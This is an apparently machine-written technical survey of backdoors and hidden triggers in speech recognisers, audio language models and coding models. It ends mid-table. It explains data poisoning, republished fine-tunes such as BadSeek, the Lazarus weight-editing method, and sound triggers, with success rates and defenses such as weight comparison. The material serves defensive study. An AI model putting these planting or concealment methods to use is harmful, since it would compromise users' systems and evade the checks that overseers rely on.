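# Hidden triggers and secret phrases in voice assistants and code-generating models

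## What a hidden trigger is and where it can sit

A hidden trigger is a feature of an input that makes an AI system do something it otherwise never does. It can be a spoken phrase, a short sound, a date or a line of code. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload. For example, a speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text, might write down a sentence nobody spoke, or a model that writes code might leave out a security check. A backdoor is the rule that links the trigger to the payload. An attacker plants it in the system without changing how the system behaves on any other input. Microsoft, which has published research on finding backdoors in language models, describes the rule as a conditional instruction the model has learned.

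The rule also has a compact mathematical form. A generative model has no single fixed answer to an input x. It gives each possible output y a probability, and the program around it picks from them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model, or "sleeper agent", as one that switches between two such distributions depending on a trigger T:

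```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)    if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x)    otherwise
```

The target distribution may put nearly all its probability on one output. In the simpler of two test tasks, the trigger makes the model write the same hostile sentence regardless of the rest of the prompt. In the other, the trigger makes the model write insecure code, whose details still depend on the request.

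"Contains" has a broad meaning here. In text, T is a string of characters, but in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) allowed T to be any property that an input either has or lacks. That includes a click in a recording, a certain person's voice, or a date later than a chosen day. The formula is also idealized, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the payload. In the smallest model they report on, with 270 million parameters, one piece of a five-piece trigger was enough about half the time.

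Backdoors in neural networks go back at least to Geigel (2013), who built a proof of concept of a "neural network Trojan" using a compromised dataset and modified code. The network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stored a malicious payload alongside the data for its normal task, and one specific input activated the payload. Gu and colleagues left their network's structure unchanged and altered only its training data. They added pictures of traffic signs with a small sticker and labelled the stop signs among them as speed limits. With three different stickers, the resulting networks classified 90 to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed between 87 and 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained on unaltered data. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified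 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### From a spoken request to an action

Suppose someone says the wake word to a home assistant and asks it to move a dentist appointment to Friday. The assistant first has to detect the wake word. Apple does this on the device, where a small, low-power network continuously analyses the microphone signal and discards audio that lacks the wake word. A larger model then re-scores the remaining audio, and on personal devices a speaker-recognition model compares the voice with the owner's. Apple's engineers call the wake word a "trigger phrase" and an accidental activation a "false trigger", but a wake word is not a hidden trigger, since users know it and say it on purpose. A hidden trigger at this stage would be another sound that a tampered detector also accepts.

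The speech recogniser turns audio into a transcript. Anything in the recording could serve as a trigger here, including the words, background noise and the speaker's voice, and the payload is a false transcript.

Next, software has to work out what the user wants. Around 2016, developers building services for Amazon's Alexa used intent classification, which sorts a sentence into one of a set of expected commands. According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), language models now do this work in the newer Alexa+, and a routing system matches each request with one of several models. The language model doesn't receive the click or the voice, so a backdoor in it needs a text trigger, either a phrase in the transcript or something the system adds to it, such as today's date.

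In the last stage, the assistant carries out an action. In Alexa+, the language models do this by calling "experts", Amazon's term for groups of systems, instructions and programming interfaces that carry out tasks. Much of this is ordinary software, but the text it returns, such as the title of a calendar entry, becomes new input to the language model and may also contain a trigger.

A backdoor in one stage of a voice assistant can cause harm in another. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recogniser to add a request for a bank transfer to the transcript when one particular person spoke. Language models without a backdoor then read those transcripts in a simulated bank and often made the transfer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends a chain of separate stages for developers who want to store the transcript and run policy checks before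 the agent responds. Such checks can stop a forbidden request, but they are less useful when the backdoor is in the recogniser, because a false transcript can look normal until somebody compares it with the recording.

### Audio language models

An audio language model takes sound directly and needs no separate transcript. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) examined which components of one such model can carry a backdoor. Its audio encoder turns the dentist request into lists of numbers. A small network, the connector, converts these into the language model's input format, and the language model combines them with a written instruction to produce the answer. Information about who is speaking, and how, can reach the language model, so a sound trigger can affect the answer directly. The written instruction could also contain a text trigger.

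The trigger was the click of a typewriter key. One payload was a fixed false transcript, and the other was the label "angry" for the speaker's emotion. Fortier and colleagues first trained a single component on poisoned examples, which are made to teach the link between trigger and payload, and kept clean versions of the other two. They then took a component from a fully backdoored system, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data. The table shows what share of the clips containing the click produced the payload.

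| Component | Only this one learns from poisoned examples: transcript / emotion | Backdoored component in a clean system: transcript / emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% / 90.1% | 0.0% / 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% / 85.3% | 0.0% / 19.1% |
| Language model | 0.0% / 57.1% | 0.0% / 17.2% |

The encoder is the best place for a backdoor that responds to sound. The right-hand column matters to a developer who downloads a ready-made component and trains the rest honestly. In that situation, only the emotion backdoor in the encoder clearly survived. The 17% and 19% below it are close to the one in six expected from guessing among the six emotions in the data. The language model had only 1.1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the roles of the encoder and language model may differ in a large system.

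Commercial products also combine the two designs. OpenAI offers a live voice model that handles the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend model, so an attacker could target either model.

### From a request for code to a running program

A completion model suggests the next piece of code from the code already written, without the programmer typing a request. The editor sends the model the text around the cursor, often with the file name and extracts from other files. A trigger could sit anywhere in that text, such as in a comment, a function name, or the line that loads a certain library. Programs normally contain these things, so the victim may supply the trigger without any help from the attacker. The payload can only be a suggestion, so it does harm only if the programmer accepts it.

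A coding agent also runs commands, edits files and calls tools. Asked to repair a failing test, it might open the test file, run the test, read the error message, change a line and run the test again. Each step adds text to the input, so the trigger can arrive partway through the job. It might be in the user's request or the agent's standing instructions, which often include the date, or in a file, web page or error message that the agent reads later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "resource control" for an attacker's control over outside material that a model reads while in use. The payload can be an action, such as deleting a file or sending data elsewhere, and it may take effect before anyone reviews it.

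### Backdoors, crafted inputs and secret commands

If a voice assistant unlocks a door after an odd noise, its model may have a backdoor, the noise may have fooled a model that has no backdoor, or a programmer may have written a secret command into the assistant's ordinary code. These three attacks differ in what the attacker must control.

| Case | Before the system is in use | While it is in use |
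|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the model | Training data, the training program or the weights | Live input, unless the trigger occurs by itself |
| Crafted input, no backdoor | Nothing | Live input, direct or through material the model reads |
| Secret command in program code | The program, or code packed with the model | Live input, unless the command waits for something like a date |

Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that backdoor attacks were the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. The bank-transfer experiment by Krčo and colleagues is an exception. Its trigger was a person's natural voice, so the attacker didn't need to control the live input and could wait for that person to speak.

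A crafted input exploits a weakness that a model has even if nobody tampered with its training. For images and sounds, such an input is usually called an adversarial example. Gu and colleagues contrasted backdoors with an earlier attack on stop signs, in which other researchers had to design stickers that a network without a backdoor would misread. An attacker who plants a backdoor can pick any sticker and train the network to react to it. Language models have a related weakness, prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an application joins to its own trusted prompt. Commands that people cannot hear or see are also crafted inputs if a model without a backdoor acts on them.

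A secret command in program code is the oldest of these problems, and ordinary software security deals with it. Microsoft points out that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with both. Malicious code inside a model file may run as soon as someone loads the file. Malware scanners look for such code, but a backdoor in the weights contains none for them to find.

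Replacing the weights with honestly trained ones, while leaving everything else unchanged, helps distinguish the cases. The replacement removes a backdoor in the weights, but a secret command in the program still works. A crafted input may also work, though sometimes only after the attacker adapts it to the new weights. Some attacks fit more than one case. Geigel's Trojan needed both altered data and altered code, and a backdoored coding model can write a secret command, itself a conventional backdoor, into a customer's program.

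### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works and how well it is hidden. Suppose a voice assistant's speech recogniser has a backdoor. When a door chime sounds in the background, the recogniser writes "unlock the garage" instead of what the user said. Knowing this, testers record 1,000 clips, 200 with the chime and 800 without.

- **Attack success rate** is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. The false sentence appears for 184 of the 200 clips with the chime, so the rate is 184 / 200 = 92%.
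- **False trigger rate** is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the payload anyway. That happens in 4 of the other 800 clips: 4 / 800 = 0.5%.
- **Clean performance** is how well the model does its normal task when no trigger is present. For a speech recogniser the usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The 800 clips contain 8,000 words, and the transcripts contain 320 errors: 320 / 8,000 = 4.0%. Before the tampering, the same recogniser made 280 errors on them, or 3.5%.

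The four false activations, at about ten words each, could account for the whole difference of 40 errors. Pooling the clips and reporting 188 payloads in 1,000 would be a mistake, because that figure depends mostly on how many chimes the testers chose to include.

A false trigger rate of 0.5% would make this backdoor impractical once deployed. If the chime occurs in one request out of 10,000, a million requests include 100 with the chime, which produce 92 payloads. The other 999,900 requests produce about 5,000. Users would complain about garage commands they never gave long before the attacker got much use out of the backdoor.

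Names for the attack success rate vary between papers, so published figures need some care. Fortier and colleagues write "attack effectiveness rate" because the usual abbreviation, ASR, also stands for automatic speech recognition. Krčo and colleagues write "backdoor success rate". In one of their experiments, a chosen actor's voice made the speech recogniser Whisper-medium output a fixed phrase. The attack success rate was 90.2%, and the false trigger rate on other speakers was 1.7%. The attack's effect on clean performance depended heavily on the test. The word error rate rose only from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings also used to train the attack. It rose from 6.69% to 13.24% on FLEURS, which the attackers had kept out of training. A buyer who tested the recogniser only on audiobooks could easily have missed the damage.

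## How a trigger is put into a model

An attacker can put a trigger into a model in three ways, each requiring more access than the last. Someone with no access can publish poisoned examples on the web and hope that a developer collects them as training data. Someone who can download a model can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and then republish it. Someone who can write to the stored weights can change a few of them directly, with hardly any training.

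### Poisoned examples in public training data

A language model starts with pretraining, a long round of training on text mostly from the public web, where anyone can add text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more data. A common rule is to use 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each weight in the model. By that rule, a model with 13 billion weights is trained on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who needed 0.1% of them would have to supply about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

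Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters at all. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. It trained all four sizes by the rule of 20 training tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and did each run three times.

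A poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The payload was therefore gibberish. This payload is already measurable during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, by contrast, becomes visible only after further training has taught the model to refuse them. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text of m tokens is, averaged over its tokens:

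```
perplexity = exp( −(1/m) · Σ log p(token_i | earlier tokens) )
```

A perplexity of 20 means each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a success, because an increase that large meant the text had noticeably degraded.

The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the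 smaller share of poisoned data.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a payload that made the model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published intermediate copies. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when a batch contained many of them. Because training changes the weights once per batch, the team suspects that a model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, an attacker benefits from having poisoned documents scattered across the training set, as web pages probably would be anyway.

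The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, in which the model complied with a harmful request followed by the trigger, they added one in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack succeeded. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. It complied with 7% of those that contained a similar but wrong phrase.

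They also planted the German payload in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. An attack success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The team fitted a curve to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

```
attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)
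```

Solving for b shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires about five more poisoned ones. The constants are rounded and other curves fit about as well, so the formula describes the range tested and may not hold far outside it. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights, mattered much more than n. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

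A backdoor planted this way can fade. When the team trained poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. Clean training can also help the attacker by making a backdoor harder to find by accident. In one Pythia model, it quickly stopped phrases similar to the trigger from setting off the payload. Retraining aimed at the payload worked fastest. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, but a real defender wouldn't know the payload and couldn't choose the examples so well.

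Gibberish and a change of language are simple payloads. The figure of 250 documents applies only to gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more. They did not plant insecure code during pretraining or show a backdoor surviving the full training of a commercial assistant. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites some newer evidence on both points. In work from the same year, poisoned pretraining data taught agents to run an attacker's commands, and the backdoors survived later clean training. Poisoned pretraining data can therefore plant dangerous payloads, and poisoned code files can do similar harm in completion models.

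### Fine-tuning a model and republishing it

An attacker who fine-tunes a model chooses all the examples and settings and can test the result before anyone else sees it. The difficulty is getting people to use the model, which is easier on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face because many users there download modified versions of well-known models.

BadSeek is a public demonstration of this route. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), the engineer Shrivu Shankar described how he made it from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. A request for a web page triggers BadSeek to add a script tag that loads code from a domain he chose. In a second version, set up to detect fraudulent email, the trigger is a sender's address at his domain, and the model classifies any such message as safe.

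Shankar planted a backdoor by changing only a model's first layer, using no examples of malicious code. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next. He took pairs of standing instructions, one harmless and one with an added order to plant the backdoor. He then trained the first layer to turn the harmless version into the hidden states that the malicious version would normally produce. The later layers are unchanged, but they work as though the developer had given the malicious order. This took fewer than 100 example instructions and 30 minutes on a single GPU. He called the result reliable but gave no attack success rate.

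The method had an obvious weakness, because BadSeek revealed the hidden instruction when someone asked for its instructions. Shankar thought further training could easily remove this weakness. He also doubted code review as a defense, because a payload can be as small as one wrong character in a package name, and a developer may run the code before anyone reviews it.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code, used even fewer examples. She began with a harmless test, described in a social media post quoted by *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. JavaScript programmers usually write variable names like "userName". She fine-tuned a model to write "user_name" instead, even when the prompt told it to use the usual style. Then she replaced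 the naming habit with a security flaw. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, but an attacker who runs the fine-tuning can raise the learning rate, which someone who slips examples into another company's data cannot do. The task may also have been easier. By the press descriptions, Paxton-Fear's model wrote vulnerable code consistently, without waiting for a special phrase. A payload that appears all the time takes less training than one that must stay hidden, but an ordinary test of the model's code is much more likely to expose it.

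The security company AISLE showed that a narrow trigger also takes little time and hardware to add. In July 2026 it fine-tuned five open-weight models to add a payload when somebody asked for changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that the payload appeared in 100% of those edits. One person did the work, and each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU.

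People disagree about what such experiments mean for open-weight models. Two of Paxton-Fear's colleagues argued that even when the weights are public, almost nobody can predict from them how a model will behave. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* answers that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so users who accept only the hash of the official release are safe from it. It adds that every known detection method needs some kind of access to the model, which only open weights provide.

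Checking a model's hash helps only people who run the official release. Zeng and colleagues note that users often run a compressed copy, a fine-tune or a merge of several models. For those files, a matching hash shows only that the download is the same as what the uploader posted. A hash check also can't help if the original developer, or someone inside the company, planted the backdoor before release.

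### Editing the weights directly

A language model does most of its computation in neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into a single number. Researchers at Microsoft call a neuron dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on normal inputs. Their method, Lazarus, repurposes a few dormant neurons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea on its own in February 2026, and the Microsoft team developed and tested it before publishing in November.

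Lazarus changes neurons in the last block of the model that contains them, close to the point where the model picks its next token. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Neuron n has two sets of input weights, g and u, and one set of output weights, d. The block computes:

```
output = Σ_n  a_n(h) · d_n
a_n(h) = silu(g_n · h) × (u_n · h)        silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))
```

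The function silu works like a gate. For z = −10 it gives about −0.0005, so the neuron adds almost nothing, and for z = 10 it gives almost exactly 10. The attacker sets g so that the gate stays shut on ordinary text and opens after the trigger, and sets d so that the open neuron makes one particular token overwhelmingly likely. Each neuron produces one token of the payload, and the next neuron opens once that token is in place. A payload of seven tokens needs about seven neurons. Seven tokens are enough for a command that downloads and runs a longer program, so the damage is limited by the agent's permissions rather than by the small size of the edit.

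Earlier researchers had also edited weights to plant backdoors, and the security company Synacktiv tried to do this in coding models with as few changes as possible. According to Zeng and colleagues, methods that spread the edit over many weights lose exact control as the target text gets longer. Assigning one neuron to each token avoids this problem. Exact control matters because an agent's software acts on a command only if the format is exactly right.

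The edit can be calculated directly, without training. The results below come from a refined version, in which a few hundred training steps adjust only the edited neurons. Zeng and colleagues fitted the neurons on recordings of agents at work, some with the trigger and some without.

| Model | Neurons changed | Recordings used | Attack success rate | False triggers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
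| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None |

The block in Nemotron, a model from the chip company Nvidia, has more than 12,000 neurons. The attack on Qwen3.6-27B was clearly less reliable and needed far more recordings to get past 80%, although the paper's summary describes Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, as equally vulnerable. The edited Qwen scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work. The attacker also has to guess which software will run the model, since different agent programs expect commands in different formats. When the team moved one edit to a format it had not been fitted to, the model produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

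Lazarus worked with triggers in user requests and with triggers in tool output. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an edited Nemotron model was repairing a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

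#### Comparing the weights with the original

The main countermeasure is to subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's and look at what remains. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights by small amounts, while Lazarus changes a few neurons by a lot, so the edited neurons should stand out. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends this check before a model is deployed and after every update.

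The comparison requires a trustworthy original. Without one, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited test models, but also 9.7% of the unedited ones. If a site hosted 10,000 models and ten of them had been edited this way, the detector would catch about nine and raise about 970 false alarms. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection depends on having the unmodified weights.

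Attackers may also adapt. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, said that catching experimental edits doesn't prove a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. BadSeek is an example, because its changes fill a whole layer instead of a few neurons. Shankar plotted the difference between his model and the original but could not tell what the change did. He added that an attacker could pass such differences off as small improvements or rounding errors from compression. A comparison would still show that something had changed, and an edit confined to one layer might look odd to an expert. Comparing models doesn't help against poisoned pretraining data, because no clean version of the model ever existed.

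### Cost, access and observed use

Poisoned web documents take almost no effort to write. Anyone who can publish online could try, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But the attacker can't make a developer collect the documents or keep them after filtering, and can't test the backdoor until the model is released. An attacker might also poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating the outside contractors that companies often buy it from, though there has been much less research on how practical this is.

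The cost of fine-tuning depends mostly on the size of the model. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the company Chaos Labs used an ordinary phrase as the trigger in a small model. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, for a public puzzle. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant's account, estimates that this took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour, all three together would cost $40,000, which a criminal group or a state could easily afford.

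Lazarus needs the least computing power, but the attacker must have access to the model's weights. This is easy with an open-weight model, though the attacker must then distribute the altered copy, as with a fine-tune. Altering a company's private model requires an insider, a stolen account, or a break-in to the systems that build and store it. An attacker can also target a single computer. Origin, which trained a small backdoored add-on for a model on a desktop machine, points out that anyone able to write to a device could replace its model with an altered copy.

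Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and none of the work described here reports a learned trigger used against real victims. The company Mithril Security came closest to a field test in 2023, when it edited a model to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. Criminals have also uploaded harmful models to the site, but Synacktiv reports that these hid malicious code in the model file rather than using a learned trigger. The lack of reported cases may be partly because malware scanners do not detect learned triggers.

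## Sounds as triggers in speech recognition

A speech model can learn to react to a sound that contains no words. An attacker plants such a trigger by mixing the same sound into some of the recordings a developer will train on and replacing their correct transcripts or labels with a false one. The model learns to give the false answer whenever the sound is present, because the sound appears in all of the altered recordings and none of the others.

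A digital recording is a list of numbers, each a measurement of air pressure at one moment, so mixing is simple addition. If s is the speech and t is the trigger sound, the poisoned recording is:

```
poisoned(i) = s(i) + α · t(i − k)
```

The attacker chooses α, which sets the volume of the trigger, and k, which sets the moment it starts. Many early attacks kept k fixed. In a real room an attacker can't know exactly when somebody will speak, so *FlowMur* (2023) and other later attacks vary k during training.

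Papers usually give the trigger's volume as a signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). The speech counts as the signal and the trigger as the noise:

```
SNR = 10 · log10( average power of speech / average power of trigger )
```

At a speech-to-trigger ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the trigger have equal power, so the trigger is about as loud as the voice and easy to hear. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the trigger, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times. An audible trigger can still go unnoticed if people expect the sound, such as typing in an office.

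### Early attacks on small classifiers

Until about 2023, most of this research used classifiers that recognise at most a few dozen command words in one-second clips. These models are far smaller than today's speech recognisers, and a trigger can only make them output a wrong word from the list. The experiments are now useful mainly for the variety of sounds they tested as triggers.

Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, as a trigger. In their main tests, they altered at most 80 training clips for two of their three networks, or 0.59% of a training set with ten words. With the better triggers, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Longer tones worked better, and because the tone is inaudible, an attacker can play it for the whole clip.

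The tone is too high for most speech recognisers to capture. A recording captures only frequencies below half its sampling rate (the number of measurements per second). Speech recognisers usually take 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), so they lose everything above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues had to convert their speech clips to 44.1 kHz before they could add the tone. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, tried the same tone on command words at 16 kHz. The attack success rate was 14.6% in one type of network and 2.5% in another.

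In a 2023 conference paper, Xin and colleagues used rain, a whistle and birdsong as triggers, all of which an ordinary microphone can easily pick up. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, about 1,000 clips, every sound had an attack success rate above 99% in the first network and above 96% in the second. A tenth of a second of rain was enough for a success rate above 90%. They also tested a version that leaves every label correct, so a person checking the data finds no wrong labels. It needed more poisoned clips, but at 5% it still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the first network.

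Xin and colleagues count it as an advantage that real rain can set off the backdoor without the attacker being there. This helps an attacker who wants to cause disruption but is a drawback for one who wants to stay hidden, since users may notice that their assistant fails whenever it rains. In *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead generated artificial sounds under a second long that imitate birdsong or footsteps. They inserted the sounds at varying positions during training, and the attack worked on both command words and speaker recognition.

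Other attacks alter the speech itself instead of adding a sound. *Going In Style* (2022) used electric-guitar effects and reached an attack success rate of up to 96%. *GDBack* (2026) targeted models that identify speakers. Its trigger is a filter that delays some frequencies more than others but leaves the strength of each unchanged.

#### Clicks that impersonate chosen speakers

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, August 2025) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose what the trigger does. The researchers trained a model to tell 5,994 people apart by voice. To impersonate one of them, they added a 220-millisecond click from an object such as a pen or a computer mouse to 20% of the recordings of 250 speakers, and labelled those recordings with the target's name. The poisoned recordings made up 0.85% of the training data. After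 training, the model attributed 97.5% of recordings containing the click to the target.

They then planted up to 50 different clicks in one model, each tied to a different person. The model almost never confused the clicks, and its accuracy on normal recordings fell by only about one percentage point. But the average attack success rate dropped to 66%. The poisoned recordings also made up a sixth of the training data, a share few outside attackers could supply.

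The click's volume had a modest effect. When the team trained with clicks of varying loudness, the attack on a single target succeeded 84.8% of the time at the quietest setting and 93.3% at the loudest, where the click had about four times as much power. In these results a higher decibel figure means a louder click, whereas in the formula above it means a quieter one.

A bank that checks callers' voices has a harder task because its customers were not in the model's training data. For this case, the team targeted the training speaker whose voice was most similar to the customer's. The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time for very similar pairs, but an attacker can't count on finding such a pair for a given customer.

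### Whole sentences in Whisper

Modern speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribe whole sentences, so the payload can be a complete command. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagined a robotics laboratory that downloads a poisoned dataset and uses it to fine-tune Whisper to control a vehicle. Seven people recorded 100 instructions each. The team added a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm or the noise of a hydraulic lift to the beginning or end of some clips, and inserted a phrase such as "shut down" into their otherwise correct transcripts.

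Bartolini and colleagues ran 500 fine-tuning sessions on Whisper Tiny, a version with 39 million weights, varying the sounds, phrases and amount of poison. At a poisoning rate of 5% (about 85 clips), the attack success rate averaged around 90% for triggers placed before or after speech. The word error rate on normal speech changed by less than half a percentage point. The hydraulic lift sound had a lower success rate, about 60%, when no one was speaking. They suspect that it sounded too much like the workshop noise in the training set, which they had paired with empty transcripts.

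These percentages can mislead when datasets differ in size. Five percent was about 85 clips here and 1,000 for Xin and colleagues, while the ultrasonic attack needed at most 80. Souly and colleagues found that in text models, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. If audio models behave similarly, large speech datasets would be less safe than a 5% figure suggests.

#### What a voice activity detector can remove

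A voice activity detector finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, so a system can discard the rest. This seems like a natural defense against a car-horn trigger, and Bartolini and colleagues tested it in the same paper. They used Silero VAD, which scores how likely each short chunk of audio is to be speech. They also lowered the volume before scoring, after noticing that this reduced the scores of other sounds but hardly affected those of speech.

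The Silero detector nearly stopped the finger snap and the hydraulic lift from working as triggers. It was least effective against a car horn straight after a spoken sentence, where the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. This is likely because Silero's score for each chunk of audio depends partly on the chunks before it, so a horn that follows speech can be mistaken for speech.

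The defense also removes some real speech. At the settings the team recommends, the word error rate rose from 1% to 4%, and the most aggressive settings raised it to 9.5%. Because the defense cuts out whole chunks of audio, it also can't remove a sound that overlaps the words without removing the words too.

### Backdoors in speech foundation models

Many developers build on a speech foundation model, a general-purpose network that turns audio into lists of numbers, called representations. They then train it for a particular job such as transcription or speaker recognition. An attacker who republishes a backdoored foundation model doesn't know which job a victim will choose, and so can't teach it a particular false sentence. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, therefore made the payload a general failure. They trained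 two such models, HuBERT and WavLM, to minimize:

```
loss = κ · distance( representation of a clip with the trigger, v ) + normal training loss
```

Here v is a fixed list of ones, and κ, set to 1,000, controls how much the backdoor counts relative to normal performance. The training pushes every clip with the trigger towards the same representation, regardless of what anyone said, so whatever the victim later builds on top receives almost no information about the speech. The attack took one pass through about 115 hours of audio and did not require the original training data.

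The main trigger was a siren with a tenth of the power of the speech. In a transcription test with HuBERT, the siren raised the word error rate from 11.2% to 13.8% in a clean model and from 11.5% to 99.9% in the backdoored model. Performance also dropped on the other eight tasks, including speaker and emotion recognition.

Yun and colleagues also found that an attacker can avoid accidental activation by using a sequence of ordinary sounds as the trigger. They trained a model to react to a beep followed by a bark, and that sequence raised its word error rate to 81.9%. A beep alone, a bark alone, or the two in reverse order left the rate below 15%.

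The backdoor survived the usual fine-tuning for a new task. Long fine-tuning of the whole network weakened it, but a developer would have to repeat that extra training for each task.

### Noise, speaking rate and emotion in audio language models

An audio language model can respond to how someone speaks as well as to the words. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, used this to make three models answer harmful spoken requests that they would normally refuse. They added triggers to 5% of the examples in a training set of harmful requests, and mixed in 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve normal behaviour. The triggers were background noise and changes to the speaking rate, emotion, accent or volume. The table gives averages for the three models, with and without Silero VAD.

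| Trigger | Attack success rate | With voice activity detector |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% |
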